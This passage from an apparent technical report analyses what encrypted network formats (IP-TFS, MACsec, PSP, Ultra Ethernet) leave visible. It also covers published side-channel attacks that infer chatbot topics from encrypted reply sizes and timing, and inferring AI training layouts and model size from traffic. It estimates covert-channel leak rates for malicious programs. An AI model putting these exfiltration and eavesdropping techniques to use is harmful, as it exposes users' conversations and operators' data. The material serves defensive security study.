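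To prevent this, *Pacer* (2019), a system for hiding traffic patterns in cloud computing, requires the code that handles unencrypted data to take the same time whatever the data contains. It also requires that other programs be unable to slow that code down, for example by competing for the same processor. A separate encryptor meets the second requirement more easily than software on a busy server, because users can't run their own programs on the encryptor.

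### What Linux implements

The best-documented recent implementation of RFC 9347 is in Linux, and it doesn't send at a constant rate. The code arrived with the networking updates for version 6.14 in early 2025, according to the Linux kernel's *History log of /linux/net/xfrm/xfrm_iptfs.c*. The kernel option text describes it as "demand driven (i.e., non-constant send rate)". It also has no congestion control, because the send rate isn't constant.

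Christian Hopps, who wrote the standard, also wrote the Linux code. In *xfrm*, the change that introduced the new mode, Hopps says the mode is meant to carry small packets more efficiently and solve problems with packet size limits. The initial settings include a packet size but no send rate. Developers were still maintaining the code in July 2026, the date of a Linux kernel fix by Chen YanJun.

Linux users therefore get the packing but not the constant rate. Packing several inner packets together may hide some of their sizes, but an observer can still see when the tunnel is busy and roughly how much it carries. The observer may also notice the pauses in a single phone call.

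## Data-centre Ethernet: headers left readable for the network

Broadcom (2026), which makes chips for AI networks, lists MACsec, PSP and Ultra Ethernet's security layer as options for securing such networks in a table it calls illustrative. The same presentation includes an 800-gigabit-per-second network card.

MACsec encrypts Ethernet frames on one cable at a time. The switch at the end of the cable decrypts each frame, so it can read whatever it needs. PSP and Ultra Ethernet keep packets encrypted all the way from one machine to another. The switches in between have no keys, so more of each packet has to stay readable.

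### MACsec, field by field

MACsec (IEEE standard 802.1AE) inserts a short security tag after the two Ethernet addresses, encrypts everything after the tag, and adds an integrity check at the end.

| Part of the frame | Bytes | Readable? | What an observer learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destination and source addresses | 12 | Yes | Which network ports are communicating |
| MACsec type code | 2 | Yes | That the frame uses MACsec |
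| Control bits and key number | 1 | Yes | When the operator changes keys |
| Short length | 1 | Yes | The length of the data, if under 48 bytes |
| Packet number | 4 | Yes | How many frames have gone before |
| Channel identifier | 0 or 8 | Yes | Which device the keys belong to |
| Original type code, IP header and data | Varies | No | |
| Integrity check | 16 | Yes | Nothing about the content |
| Frame checksum | 4 | Yes | Nothing about the content |

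The DSCP and ECN bits are in the IP header, so MACsec encrypts them and doesn't need to copy them anywhere. In this it resembles the old link encryptors, and it shares their main limitation, which is that the owner has to trust every switch along the way. MACsec doesn't hide sizes or timing. The encrypted part is exactly as long as the original, whereas ESP at least pads to a multiple of four bytes.

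As with IP encryptors, a malicious program can signal by choosing where to send each packet. With 64 machines on the same Ethernet network, it can signal at most 146 megabits per second this way over an 800-gigabit link carrying 4,096-byte packets.

Some MACsec links run through another company's network. For these links, IEEE's *802.1AE* covers "Ethernet Data Encryption devices", which encrypt a customer's traffic but still let the customer select one of the provider's services. The information that selects the service therefore has to stay readable.

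MACsec also has an optional confidentiality offset, which delays the start of encryption by a fixed number of bytes. Extreme Networks' *Configure the Confidentiality Offset on a Port*, a switch manual, says the purpose is to let intermediate devices inspect and classify traffic. The option is off by default. According to the manual, an offset of 30 bytes leaves the IPv4 and TCP or UDP headers readable, and an offset of 50 does the same for IPv6.

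That slightly overstates what is visible for TCP. The first 30 bytes hold a two-byte type code, a 20-byte IPv4 header and eight more bytes. Those eight bytes cover a whole UDP header but only part of a TCP header, which is at least 20 bytes long. An observer can read the TCP port numbers and sequence number, but the acknowledgement number, flags and receive window stay encrypted.

The offset is useful only to a device that sits between the two ends of a MACsec link and has no key, such as a monitoring tap, because the switch at the far end decrypts the whole frame. It also gives a malicious program more fields through which to leak data. With IPv4, the 16-bit packet identifier and the TCP initial sequence number become readable again, two of the fields that Murdoch and Lewis's Alice lost when she had to send through a tunnel encryptor. The identifier alone could carry at most 391 megabits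 per second on the 800-gigabit link.

### PSP's offset

Google designed PSP (the PSP Security Protocol) to encrypt traffic within and between its data centres. It borrows from ESP but uses simpler headers, and the network card doesn't have to store a separate set of keys for every connection. In Google's *Announcing PSP's cryptographic hardware offload at scale is now open source*, a packet consists of these parts, in order:

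1. the original IP header
2. a new UDP header with a fixed destination port
3. the PSP header
4. the original TCP or UDP header and its data
5. an integrity check

Keeping the original IP header in front exposes more than an IPsec tunnel does. An observer sees the addresses of the two machines rather than those of two encryptors, along with the packet identifier, DSCP and ECN bits that the sending machine chose. PSP also has a tunnel mode, which puts the whole original packet behind a new IP header.

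PSP has a setting called the crypt offset, which lets encryption start further into the packet instead of immediately after the PSP header. Google uses it to leave part of the TCP header readable. The integrity check still covers that part, so nobody can change it without detection.

The offset is there for monitoring. Google's engineers sample packets in the network and use the readable bytes to identify the application that sent them. They call this a critical feature and say IPsec can't provide it.

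Load balancing needs a different readable field. When several paths lead to the same destination, a switch usually picks one by hashing the packet's addresses and port numbers, so that all packets of one connection take the same path and arrive in order. If every encrypted packet between two machines had the same outer header, all their traffic would take one path. The sender therefore varies the source port in the new UDP header from connection to connection, so switches can spread the load even when the crypt offset is zero.

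The test software in Google's *psp-open-source project* counts the offset in units of four bytes and gives 1, 6 and 11 as example values. They correspond exactly to the port numbers, with or without an inner IP header in front:

| Setting | Readable bytes | What they contain |
|---|---|---|
| MACsec, offset 30 | 30 | Type code, IPv4 header, first 8 bytes of TCP or UDP |
| MACsec, offset 50 | 50 | Type code, IPv6 header, first 8 bytes of TCP or UDP |
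| PSP without a tunnel, offset 1 | 4 | Source and destination ports |
| PSP tunnel with IPv4, offset 6 | 24 | Inner IPv4 header and both ports |
| PSP tunnel with IPv6, offset 11 | 44 | Inner IPv6 header and both ports |

In the second and third PSP settings, the tunnel no longer hides the addresses of the machines behind it.

The project also includes a test with an empty packet and an offset large enough to leave nothing to encrypt, so the software only authenticates the packet. An offset that is too large could therefore leave short messages unencrypted, and they would still pass the integrity check at the far end.

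Authentication does not stop a covert channel, because the sender chooses the values. The two ports contain 32 bits, so they could leak at most 781 megabits per second on the 800-gigabit link. At that rate, a one-gigabyte file could leak in about ten seconds, compared with 2 minutes 44 seconds through the two ECN bits. Without the offset, the outer source port still provides up to 16 bits, or 391 megabits per second, if a program can keep enough connections open to choose among all the port's values. A program that uses only a few ordinary-looking connections would leak far less.

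The same idea is now moving into IPsec. IETF's *EESP* (2026), a draft enhanced version of ESP, cites PSP and adds its own crypt offset option and a session number that can identify individual flows. In tunnel mode, ESP hides the whole inner packet and copies at most nine bits of its header into the readable outer header, whereas a 24-byte offset would expose 192 bits.

### Ultra Ethernet

Ultra Ethernet is a set of specifications for AI and supercomputer networks, written by a consortium of chip, network and cloud companies. Ultra Ethernet Consortium (2025) defines an optional security layer that encrypts packets between network endpoints and treats all switches as untrusted. By default, packets are unencrypted and carry an ordinary checksum to detect transmission errors.

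The endpoints working on one job can form a "secure domain" and share a key, from which each sender's key can be derived. This saves a large cluster from having to agree separate keys for every pair of machines. The security header contains:

- an 8-bit field with the header type and the number of the current key
- a 24-bit number that identifies the secure domain
- an optional 32-bit number that identifies the sender
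- a 16-bit epoch number, which changes when endpoints leave or rejoin
- a 48-bit counter that goes up with every packet

All of these are readable. If an administrator gives each job its own domain, an observer can tell which packets belong to the same job and count the machines working on it. Putting several jobs in one domain makes this harder, but in the mode where all endpoints in a domain share keys, any of them can then decrypt the others' traffic.

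The counter may be more revealing than its equivalent in IPsec. IPsec numbers packets separately for each security association between two encryptors. An Ultra Ethernet endpoint must increase the counter with every packet it sends, and in the shared-key mode it uses the same key for packets to all machines in the domain. Someone who captures two packets on one cable can therefore estimate how many the endpoint sent in between, including those sent to other machines or over other paths. The counter also returns to zero when the operator changes keys.

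Like PSP, Ultra Ethernet lets an administrator choose where encryption begins, by setting a cipher offset. A separate offset sets where authentication begins. Increasing the cipher offset would first expose the transport header, which contains connection identifiers and sequence numbers, and then the header that identifies the job and the process.

Google uses the offset to expose port numbers. For the most secure configuration, the Ultra Ethernet Consortium instead recommends, but does not require, that administrators set the cipher offset so that encryption starts directly after the security header. The offset may differ from packet to packet, up to a configured maximum, so anyone checking such an endpoint would want to know that maximum as well as the current setting. The consortium's *Release Notes* (2026) for version 1.0.3, published in July, list no change to these offsets.

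Ultra Ethernet also has a bypass for whole packets. Endpoints must support encrypted and unencrypted services at the same time, and the sender passes packets for an unencrypted service to the link unmodified. The specification relies on the driver and a privileged part of the network card to assign the right security settings. Each endpoint must count bypassed packets in both directions, so an administrator who expects all traffic to be encrypted can check that the counts are zero.

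The Ultra Ethernet Consortium mostly leaves traffic analysis to others. It lists watching traffic patterns among an attacker's tools, but rules side-channel attacks on both the encrypted data and the readable header out of scope.

### What the extra headers cost

The security header takes 12 or 16 bytes, depending on whether it identifies the sender, and the integrity check takes another 16. The table compares this overhead with that of the other two formats for packets carrying 4,096 bytes of data.

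| Format | Extra bytes per packet | Compared with the data |
|---|---|---|
| MACsec | 24 or 32 | 0.6% or 0.8% |
| Ultra Ethernet security | 28 or 32 | 0.7% or 0.8% |
| PSP without a tunnel | 40 | 1.0% |
| Ultra Ethernet security inside MACsec | 52 to 64 | 1.3% to 1.6% |

The combination in the last row is the layering the NSA suggested for HAIPE. Someone tapping a cable can read only the MACsec fields. It adds little bandwidth overhead, but every switch port needs encryption hardware and keys. None of the options in the table hides packet sizes or timing.

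### MAC privacy protection

IEEE's *802.1AEdk* (2023) adds that concealment to MACsec, which is named for media access control (MAC), the part of Ethernet that handles addresses and frames. The amendment puts one or more complete frames, including their addresses, inside a larger frame, and MACsec encrypts the contents.

The work was for organisations that expect well-funded adversaries and send traffic over fibre or leased circuits with guaranteed bandwidth. Seaman, who chaired the IEEE group responsible, writes in *MAC Privacy protection* (2022) that some of these organisations had already extended MACsec in non-standard ways and wanted an off-the-shelf product. The goal was to stop outsiders from linking addresses, frame sizes and transmission times with people, applications and levels of activity. The protection did not have to hide its own presence on a link.

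The format in Seaman (2020), in *Draft Standard for Local and Metropolitan Area Networks*, has the addresses of the two privacy devices on the outside. The user's addresses and data come next, inside the encrypted part, followed by padding. The sender can use this format in two ways:

- **Privacy frame.** The device encloses a single frame, optionally pads it to the next multiple of a chosen size, and sends it without waiting for a schedule.
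- **Privacy channel.** The device sends frames of a fixed size at regular intervals, packing and padding them much as IP-TFS does, but for a single Ethernet link.

An administrator assigns one of these, or no privacy protection, to each Ethernet priority. The two ends don't have to negotiate, because any compliant receiver can unpack every valid combination.

Privacy frames hide addresses and partly hide frame sizes, but they don't hide timing. Suppose frame sizes range from 64 to 4,096 bytes and the device pads each frame to a multiple of 256 bytes. An observer sees only 16 sizes instead of about 4,000, so a malicious program can signal four bits through each frame's length instead of twelve. If sizes are evenly spread, the padding averages about 128 bytes per frame. The new addresses and type code add at least 14 more.

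The administrator has to choose a privacy channel's bandwidth in advance, as with an IP-TFS tunnel. *MACsec Privacy Rate Specification* (Fedyk, 2021), a set of working notes by the amendment's editor, lists frame size, bandwidth, interval, delay and burst among the quantities to work out. In a second set, *MACsec Privacy Frame Stats* (2021), Fedyk warned that too small a frame size forces the device to split user frames.

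On an 800-gigabit link, an administrator might give the channel a tenth of the capacity, 80 gigabits per second, and use 1,500-byte frames. The device would then send a frame every 150 nanoseconds. Over an idle day it would send 864 terabytes of padding in each direction, and a one-gigabyte transfer would take at least a tenth of a second instead of a hundredth. Giving the channel the whole link would avoid that delay but increase the padding to 8.6 petabytes a day.

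These volumes are less of a problem on a private cable, because nobody else could have used the spare capacity and the receiving device discards the padding before it reaches the rest of the network. The operator still has to pay for energy and for hardware that can encrypt and decrypt at full speed all day. On a leased service with a monthly data allowance, the padding would be prohibitively expensive.

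The device spaces channel frames so that more urgent frames outside the channel can go first. A channel frame may have to wait for an urgent one to finish, so the intervals vary slightly. At 800 gigabits per second, a 4,096-byte frame takes 41 nanoseconds to send. An observer can already see the urgent frame, so the short delay reveals little more.

Mixing protected and unprotected traffic is riskier. Seaman warns in a draft note that selective protection can reveal the traffic it is meant to hide. For example, if an administrator turns on privacy frames for just one customer, anyone watching the cable can see when that customer is active. Giving each kind of traffic its own constant-rate channel would avoid this, but each channel would need enough capacity for its own peak load. The draft therefore limited a device to two privacy channels.

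MAC privacy protection can also run without MACsec, but there is little point. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *MAC Privacy Linux* explains that anyone who intercepts the traffic can then see exactly how the device has changed it. The laboratory, a US government research centre, is still building a Linux kernel module for the standard, whereas Google already runs PSP in production. Broadcom's table of options for AI networks does not include MAC privacy protection.

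### Pause frames and congestion notifications

AI clusters often use network cards that write data directly into another machine's memory, and some of these cards recover slowly from packet loss. Operators therefore try to make the network lossless, meaning that switches hardly ever drop packets because of full queues. Subramaniam (2025) lists DCQCN, a combination of pause frames and ECN, as the usual congestion control for lossless Ethernet. ECN works much as it does for TCP, except that the receiving network card reports the marks by sending a congestion notification back to the sender. If a switch's queue keeps filling anyway, the switch sends a pause frame to the device at the other end of the cable, which stops sending traffic of that queue's priority until the pause expires or the switch cancels it.

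A pause frame specifies which priorities to stop and for how long. The longest possible pause at 800 gigabits per second is 42 microseconds, so a longer blockage takes a series of frames. If the paused neighbour's queues then fill up, it has to pause the devices behind it. Someone tapping one cable may therefore learn about congestion several switches away.

MACsec normally leaves pause frames unencrypted, because the port hardware handles them at a lower layer than encryption. The IEEE has worked on an amendment, 802.1Qdt, to let MACsec protect per-priority pause frames. PSP and Ultra Ethernet security can't protect pause frames, since both encrypt packets between distant endpoints and a pause frame travels only to the next device.

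| Signal | MACsec | PSP | Ultra Ethernet security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause frame | Normally readable | Not covered | Not covered |
| ECN mark | Encrypted on each cable | Readable, and anyone can alter it | Readable, and anyone can alter it |
| Congestion report from the receiver | Encrypted on each cable | Encrypted if the card sends it through PSP | Encrypted at the recommended offset |
| Trimmed packet | Encrypted on each cable | Not used | Outer headers readable, no integrity check |

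With MACsec's confidentiality offset of 30 or 50, the ECN marks become readable too.

The last row is a feature of Ultra Ethernet. When a queue is full, a switch can trim a packet instead of dropping it, cutting off most of the data and forwarding the beginning so the receiver can quickly identify what to request again. Trimming also removes the integrity check at the end of the packet. In some configurations the receiver can still decrypt what is left, but it can't tell whether anyone has altered it. The specification therefore lets trimmed packets affect only congestion control and retransmission, not the data in memory, so an attacker who forges them can slow a job down but can't corrupt its results.

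Encrypting congestion reports does not hide how often they are sent. By default, an Ultra Ethernet endpoint that combines its acknowledgements sends one for every 16 kilobytes it receives, equivalent to four packets of 4,096 bytes. It also sends one whenever a packet arrives with an ECN mark. An observer on the return path can estimate the incoming volume from the ordinary acknowledgements and spot congestion from the extra ones.

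Pause frames can also serve as a covert channel. If a malicious program on a receiving machine can make its network card fall behind and trigger a pause in any 100-microsecond period, it can signal one bit per period by pausing or not pausing. This sends up to 10,000 bits per second to anyone watching the cable. At that rate, a 256-bit key would take about 26 milliseconds to leak, and a one-gigabyte file about nine days. An attacker on the cable can also send data into the cluster by forging pause frames, if a program inside notices that its transfers have stalled.

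Ultra Ethernet's link layer can use credits instead of pause frames. The receiving device reports to its neighbour how much buffer space has become free, and the neighbour sends only as much data as it has credit for. Ultra Ethernet's security layer doesn't cover these messages either. If they are readable, they probably reveal more than pause frames, because credits have to be sent whenever data flows, while pause frames are sent only during congestion.

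Pausing also conflicts with the privacy channel. If a pause frame stops the channel, the gap in its fixed schedule reveals to anyone watching the cable that the next switch is congested. To avoid the gap, the device could hold back user frames and keep sending padding. The padding would not add to the congestion, because the switch discards it before it reaches the full queue. To keep the congestion hidden, the pause request would also have to travel inside the encrypted channel in the other direction.

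## What packet sizes and timing reveal about AI workloads

MACsec, PSP and Ultra Ethernet's security layer all leave packet sizes and timing visible. An observer can learn more from these when the traffic closely follows the computation. A chatbot's traffic changes with almost every word of its reply. A training job repeats nearly the same pattern for weeks, but that pattern depends on the model's size and how the operator has divided the work between accelerators.

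### Why streamed replies leak word lengths

A language model writes its reply one token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time. A reply can take many seconds, so most services stream it, sending each token as soon as the model produces it. TLS, the encryption that websites use, normally adds a constant number of bytes to each message. An eavesdropper at the user's internet provider or on the same Wi-Fi network can subtract that constant to get the number of characters in each token. The gaps between messages show how fast the model is producing tokens, which varies with the model and the text.

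Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024), in *What Was Your Prompt?*, reconstructed text from these lengths. Of the 16 AI assistants they examined, 11 were vulnerable, including ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft Copilot, and three more might have been. Some assistants sent the whole reply again with each new token, but an eavesdropper could still find the token's length by subtracting the length of the previous message.

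Many different sentences can have the same token lengths. Weiss and colleagues count at least 880 four-letter nouns that could fill the first gap in "She has a ____ and a ____" and 905 five-letter nouns that could fill the second, which makes nearly 800,000 possible sentences. They trained one language model to guess a reply's opening sentence from its token lengths, and another to guess each later sentence using the previous one as context. They also trained on sample replies from the target assistant, because assistants tend to repeat stock phrases.

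The attack accurately reconstructed 29 percent of replies and identified the topic of 55 percent. Weiss and colleagues demonstrated it on live traffic from ChatGPT-4 and Copilot, both in a browser and through the APIs that other programs use to call a model.

### Whisper Leak: picking out one topic

*Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) tests an easier attack, which only detects whether a conversation is about one chosen topic. The attack can therefore work even when a service puts several tokens in each message.

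The two Microsoft researchers, McDonald and Bar Or, generated 100 ways of asking about the legality of money laundering. They sent each version 100 times to a commercial model, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They added random extra spaces to make every query unique, so that the provider couldn't answer from a cache. They recorded only the sizes and arrival times of the encrypted messages that came back. They then trained three kinds of classifier on 80 of the phrasings and tested them on recognising the other 20. They repeated this for 28 models from the main providers.

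Their score combines precision, the share of flagged conversations that really are about the topic, with recall, the share of such conversations that the attacker flags. A perfect attack scores 100 percent, and they put random guessing at 50. The attack scored above 97 percent on 17 of the 28 models. These are some of the results, using the best classifier for each column:

| Model | Tokens per message | Sizes only | Timing only | Best overall |
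|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 1.0 | 100.0% | 64.3% | 100.0% |
| Qwen2.5 Plus | 4.4 | 99.0% | 67.4% | 99.1% |
| GPT-4o mini (OpenAI) | 1.0 | 98.6% | 76.7% | 98.6% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 6.0 | 80.1% | 80.0% | 91.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.7 | 78.5% | 83.4% | 84.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 55.3 | 81.6% | 82.8% | 83.5% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 2.2 | 70.5% | 67.7% | 71.2% |

When each message holds one token, message sizes alone are usually enough for an attack. Grouping many tokens into each message blurs the sizes, but the timing still leaks information. Grouping can't fully explain why some models are harder to attack, because Qwen2.5 Plus sends more tokens per message than Nova Lite and was far easier to attack.

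Nearly half the queries in this experiment were about money laundering. In real traffic the share might be one in 10,000, so even a low false-alarm rate would matter. McDonald and Bar Or project that, for 17 models, an attacker could still catch 20 percent of the money-laundering conversations with no false alarms.

That projection rests on very little data. The figures in McDonald and Bar Or's table fit a test with only about 2,300 unrelated questions. In a test that size, a single false alarm would cut the projected precision from 100 to about 10 percent, even if the attacker catches half the target conversations. Seeing no false alarms doesn't rule out a true false-alarm rate of one in 1,000. At that rate, an attacker who catches 20 percent of the target conversations would get about 50 false alarms for each one correctly flagged. McDonald and Bar Or advise a conservative reading.

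They also say a real attacker might do better. When they collected 121,111 conversations with one model, the classifiers kept improving as the training data grew. An attacker could also watch the same person over many conversations, so no single one has to be conclusive.

### What providers changed, and what still leaks

Cloudflare responded to Weiss and colleagues in March 2024 by adding random-length padding to each message. McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI deployed fixes that August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined or never replied. The scores in the table all predate these fixes.

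According to Microsoft's *Whisper leak: a novel side channel cyberattack on remote language models* (2025), OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure cloud service now add an "obfuscation" field containing random text of varying length. Mistral's equivalent is called "p".

McDonald and Bar Or tested three defences on GPT-4o mini, which proved unusually hard to protect. They measured one defence, padding, on live Azure traffic and simulated the other two.

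| Defence | Score without | Score with | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | 97.5% | 92.9% | Longer messages |
| Five tokens per message | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in chunks |
| Dummy messages at random times | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

For most of the other models tested, grouping at least five tokens removed most of the risk. Random padding doesn't affect timing, and over a long reply the random lengths tend to average out. Sending fixed-size messages at a constant rate, as IP-TFS does with packets, would hide both sizes and timing but delay some tokens.

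Microsoft considers the attack "no longer a practical risk" on Azure. A score of 92.9 percent neither clearly supports nor refutes that, since a small drop in the score can go with many more false alarms when the topic is rare. Projected precision for padded traffic would settle the question, but McDonald and Bar Or don't give it.

*NetEcho* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) surveyed a wider range of services. The ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini chatbots grouped tokens and padded messages, so an eavesdropper saw only packets of several thousand bytes. Those companies' APIs grouped tokens but did not pad messages, and Cloudflare was the only API provider known to pad. The survey may have missed the padding that OpenAI added in August 2025.

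When a message contains only a few tokens, an observer can easily work out their number and combined length from its size. DeepSeek's API wraps every token in 264 bytes of fixed text, so an 804-byte message contains three tokens with a total of 12 characters (3 × 264 + 12 = 804).

The protection can also disappear on the way to the user. Many companies build chatbots on another provider's API. Their servers receive the grouped or padded messages, extract the text and stream it to the user one token at a time.

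Zhang and colleagues tested what remained by classifying medical and legal conversations into ten topics each. Guessing would be right about 10 percent of the time.

| Service | Setting | Medical topics | Legal topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's chatbot | Live | 98.2% | 92.9% |
| DeepSeek's API | Live | 93.7% | 88.7% |
| GPT-4o's API | Live | 73.0% | 80.7% |
| Chatbot that the researchers built on GPT | Live model, own website | 92.0% | 89.2% |
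| Chatbot behind a padded API | Laboratory | 91.6% | 89.6% |
| API on their own server, unpadded | Laboratory | 87.4% | 85.6% |

They then used language models to reconstruct whole conversations, including the prompts, and report recovering about 70 percent of the information on average. The attacker had a large advantage in both tests because the prompts came from structured collections of medical and legal text, which cover a much narrower range than ordinary conversations. The attacker could also train on similar prompts sent to the same application.

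### Leaks shown only in the laboratory

Padding every token to the same length isn't enough if the number of tokens per message varies. Many services use speculative decoding, in which a fast method predicts several tokens ahead and the main model accepts those consistent with its own predictions. The main model accepts more tokens when the text is predictable, so the number sent together depends on the text. *When Speculation Spills Secrets* (2024) reports that an eavesdropper could identify prompts more than 50 percent of the time after padding.

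The attack did better without that padding. The abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* covers four speculative-decoding methods, tested on research prototypes and on vLLM, a widely used program for running models. At a low temperature, a setting that makes replies less random, the eavesdropper picked the right prompt out of 50 between 77.6 and 100 percent of the time. At a higher temperature the range was 24 to 99.6 percent, compared with 2 percent for guessing.

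Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) conducted a later laboratory study, *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks on Cloud LLM Services*. Despite the title, they ran the models on their own server, so their recordings contain no interference from a provider's other customers. They sent 60 prompts 100 times each to ten open models and tried to infer two things from the encrypted traffic.

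Pouryousef and colleagues report 97.7 percent accuracy in identifying which model was replying. The most useful clue was the size of bursts (runs of packets in the same direction), while the total size of the reply helped little. Each model's smallest burst was nearly always the same size. They suggest that the serving software's own records may be the reason. If the cause is something as simple as the model's name appearing in every message, padding could remove this clue.

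The other was the kind of task, such as summarising text or writing code. The abstract gives an accuracy of 76.7 percent, but in the detailed results, accuracy on prompts the classifier hadn't seen reaches only 67.4 percent, compared with 16.7 percent for guessing. The classifier most often confused writing code with solving mathematical problems.

In a separate test, rewording prompts without changing their meaning cut the accuracy of model identification from 93.2 to 69.5 percent. Changing the temperature cut it to between 75.0 and 88.8 percent. The attacker had trained on traffic without these changes, so an attacker who retrained on traffic with them might recover some of the lost accuracy.

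Pouryousef and colleagues also recorded teams of two to five AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks in several steps. A classifier using all the agents' traffic identified which of ten kinds of task they were doing about 86 percent of the time. With one agent's traffic, accuracy was 66.5 or 78 percent, depending on how the agents coordinated. Without size information, accuracy was still 54 to 59 percent, because the timing of planning, working and reviewing differs between tasks. Organisations might also use such patterns in encrypted traffic to audit what AI agents do without reading what users write, and *ANT* (2026) offers a dataset for this.

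### Reconstructing training steps

Training traffic can reveal how someone is building a model, although it contains no user's sentences. Large jobs divide the work between accelerators in several ways at once. In data parallelism, copies of the model process different examples, then combine their gradients (the numbers that indicate how to adjust each parameter) at the end of each training step. In pipeline parallelism, accelerators hold different layers and pass intermediate results along. In tensor parallelism, several accelerators share the arithmetic of one layer. This takes so much communication that operators usually keep it inside one machine, where it can't be observed from network switches, although another tenant sharing the same GPU link might notice delays.

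Jiang, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *LLMPrism*, built a tool that recognises these patterns. It runs on a commercial training platform whose customers don't disclose how they have set up their jobs. The platform's switches record the start time, duration, size, addresses and route of each flow of data between machines, and the tool uses nothing else from the network:

1. It links all accelerators that exchanged traffic within, for example, one minute. It then merges groups that occupy exactly the same machines, since their remaining traffic probably stays inside those machines.
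2. It uses the longer pauses between flows to divide each pair's traffic into training steps.
3. If a pair's flows in a step are nearly always the same size, it labels the pair as pipeline neighbours. If the sizes vary, it labels them as data-parallel partners.
4. It corrects mistakes by following chains. If A and B are data-parallel partners and so are B and C, then A and C must be too.
5. It marks the end of each step at the end of the data-parallel traffic.

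On a cluster of 2,880 accelerators, the tool found 19 separate jobs from one minute of records, and the researchers confirmed them with the people running them. On five jobs of 1,024 accelerators each, also with one minute of records, it labelled 96 percent of pairs correctly before the fourth step and all of them after it. On another job of the same size, its timeline matched one from a profiler running on the accelerators to within 0.3 percent.

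These results depend on the operator knowing which accelerators share a machine and being able to collect records from every switch. Jiang and colleagues didn't test an outsider who taps a single cable. Such an outsider could probably still see the timing of the training steps, but MACsec would hide the IP addresses needed to sort the traffic into jobs.

Encryption would do little to stop the operator, because each switch decrypts MACsec traffic, and PSP and Ultra Ethernet leave the addresses readable.

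Traffic can also reveal what kind of AI work is running. *Deploying RDMA for Distributed Inference and Training At Scale* (2026) reports that the average training message in ByteDance's recommendation and advertising systems is 20 kilobytes. *Routing for Large ML Models* (2025) considers large-model training in which each machine sends 14 flows, each of more than 15 gigabits (about 1.9 gigabytes), whenever copies of the model combine their gradients. When ByteDance's models serve users, message sizes depend partly on the user's attributes, so they might also reveal something about individual users.

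### Estimating a model's size

In the simplest case, a short calculation is enough to infer a model's size, though Jiang and colleagues don't try to do this. Suppose 64 accelerators each have a full copy of a 70-billion-parameter model. At two bytes per gradient, each accelerator must combine 140 gigabytes of gradients with the others'.

A common method is ring all-reduce, in which each accelerator sends data only to the next one in a ring. Each divides its gradients into 64 pieces of about 2.2 gigabytes. For 63 rounds, every accelerator passes on one piece, and the next accelerator adds its own numbers to it. Each then holds the finished total for one piece. Another 63 rounds distribute the finished pieces to everyone. For N accelerators:

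*bytes sent by each accelerator = 2 × (N − 1) / N × gradient size*

In the example, that is 2 × 63/64 × 140, or about 276 gigabytes per accelerator per step. Transferring this much data would take 12 to 22 seconds at 100 to 180 gigabits per second, the normal range for data-parallel traffic on Jiang and colleagues' platform.

An observer can turn the formula around:

*parameters = bytes sent × N / (2 × (N − 1)) / bytes per gradient*

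The observer measures 276 gigabytes between the end of one step and the end of the next, and counts 64 accelerators in the ring. That gives 140 gigabytes of gradients, or 70 billion parameters at two bytes each. A wrong count of accelerators hardly changes the estimate, which would be 71 billion with 32 instead of 64.

Other mistakes matter much more. Throughout this table, a model with 70 billion parameters runs on 64 accelerators, and the observer assumes full copies of the model, a single ring and two-byte gradients. The figures are calculated and leave out packet headers.

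| How the job really works | Sent over the network by each accelerator | Observer's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Full copies, two-byte gradients | 276 GB | 70 billion |
| Full copies, four-byte gradients | 551 GB | 140 billion |
| Full copies, gradients compressed to half size | 138 GB | 35 billion |
| Fully sharded, two-byte values | 413 GB | 105 billion |
| Machines of eight combine their gradients internally first | 31 GB | 8 billion |

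The first row is unrealistic on common hardware. The parameters alone would take 140 gigabytes, and an H100 accelerator typically has 80 gigabytes of memory. *DMuon-2* (2026) had to shard even a 32-billion-parameter model to run it on such accelerators.

In full sharding, each accelerator stores only its share of the parameters and fetches the rest as needed. A simple version gathers the whole model twice per step, once to process the examples and once to compute the gradients, and then adds up the gradients. Each of these three operations moves almost 140 gigabytes per accelerator. Ring all-reduce is equivalent to two such operations, so the estimate for full sharding is 50% higher.

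The last row shows the largest error. The eight accelerators in a machine first combine their gradients over internal links, leaving each responsible for 17.5 gigabytes. They then combine those results with those of the other seven machines, so each sends only 2 × 7/8 × 17.5 gigabytes over the network. An observer who knows the layout can correct for this by adding up the traffic of all eight accelerators and setting N to eight, the number of machines. The same correction works if the eight accelerators use tensor parallelism and each hold an eighth of the model. With pipeline parallelism, the observer also has to add up the traffic of the stages, which a tool like LLMPrism can help identify.

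Many recent models use a mixture of experts, meaning they contain many smaller networks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. If the experts are on different machines, sending tokens between them creates traffic that grows with the number of tokens, not the number of parameters. The observer has to separate this from gradient traffic. Compression can also change the volume of traffic between experts. *Communicate the Change* (2026) calculates that one configuration of its method would cut this traffic by a factor of 2.46 with 16 accelerators and 1.82 with 128. Other configurations save less, but all would cut it by a factor of at least 1.23 with 128 accelerators.

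Timing can rule out some of these possibilities. Full sharding spreads its transfers through the step, because accelerators fetch parameters shortly before using them, while a plain all-reduce happens towards the end. Precision is harder to determine, because a 70-billion-parameter model with two-byte gradients sends the same number of gradient bytes as a 35-billion-parameter model with four-byte ones.

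## PCIe and NVLink: what encrypted accelerator links expose

Much of an AI job's traffic never reaches the Ethernet network, because it travels over shorter links inside a machine or a rack. PCIe (PCI Express) connects an accelerator to its host computer and to the network card. NVIDIA's NVLink connects accelerators directly to each other and carries the heaviest traffic, such as that from tensor parallelism.

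Tapping these links requires physical access. *Overcoming Verification Hurdles in IDE and TDISP Systems* (Manocha, 2025) lists the kinds of attack that PCIe encryption should stop, including those that use purpose-built interposers (circuit boards that fit between a card and its socket) or malicious switches. But someone who rents part of the same machine may be able to learn about other people's traffic without a tap, because that traffic can slow down their own.

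### PCIe, field by field

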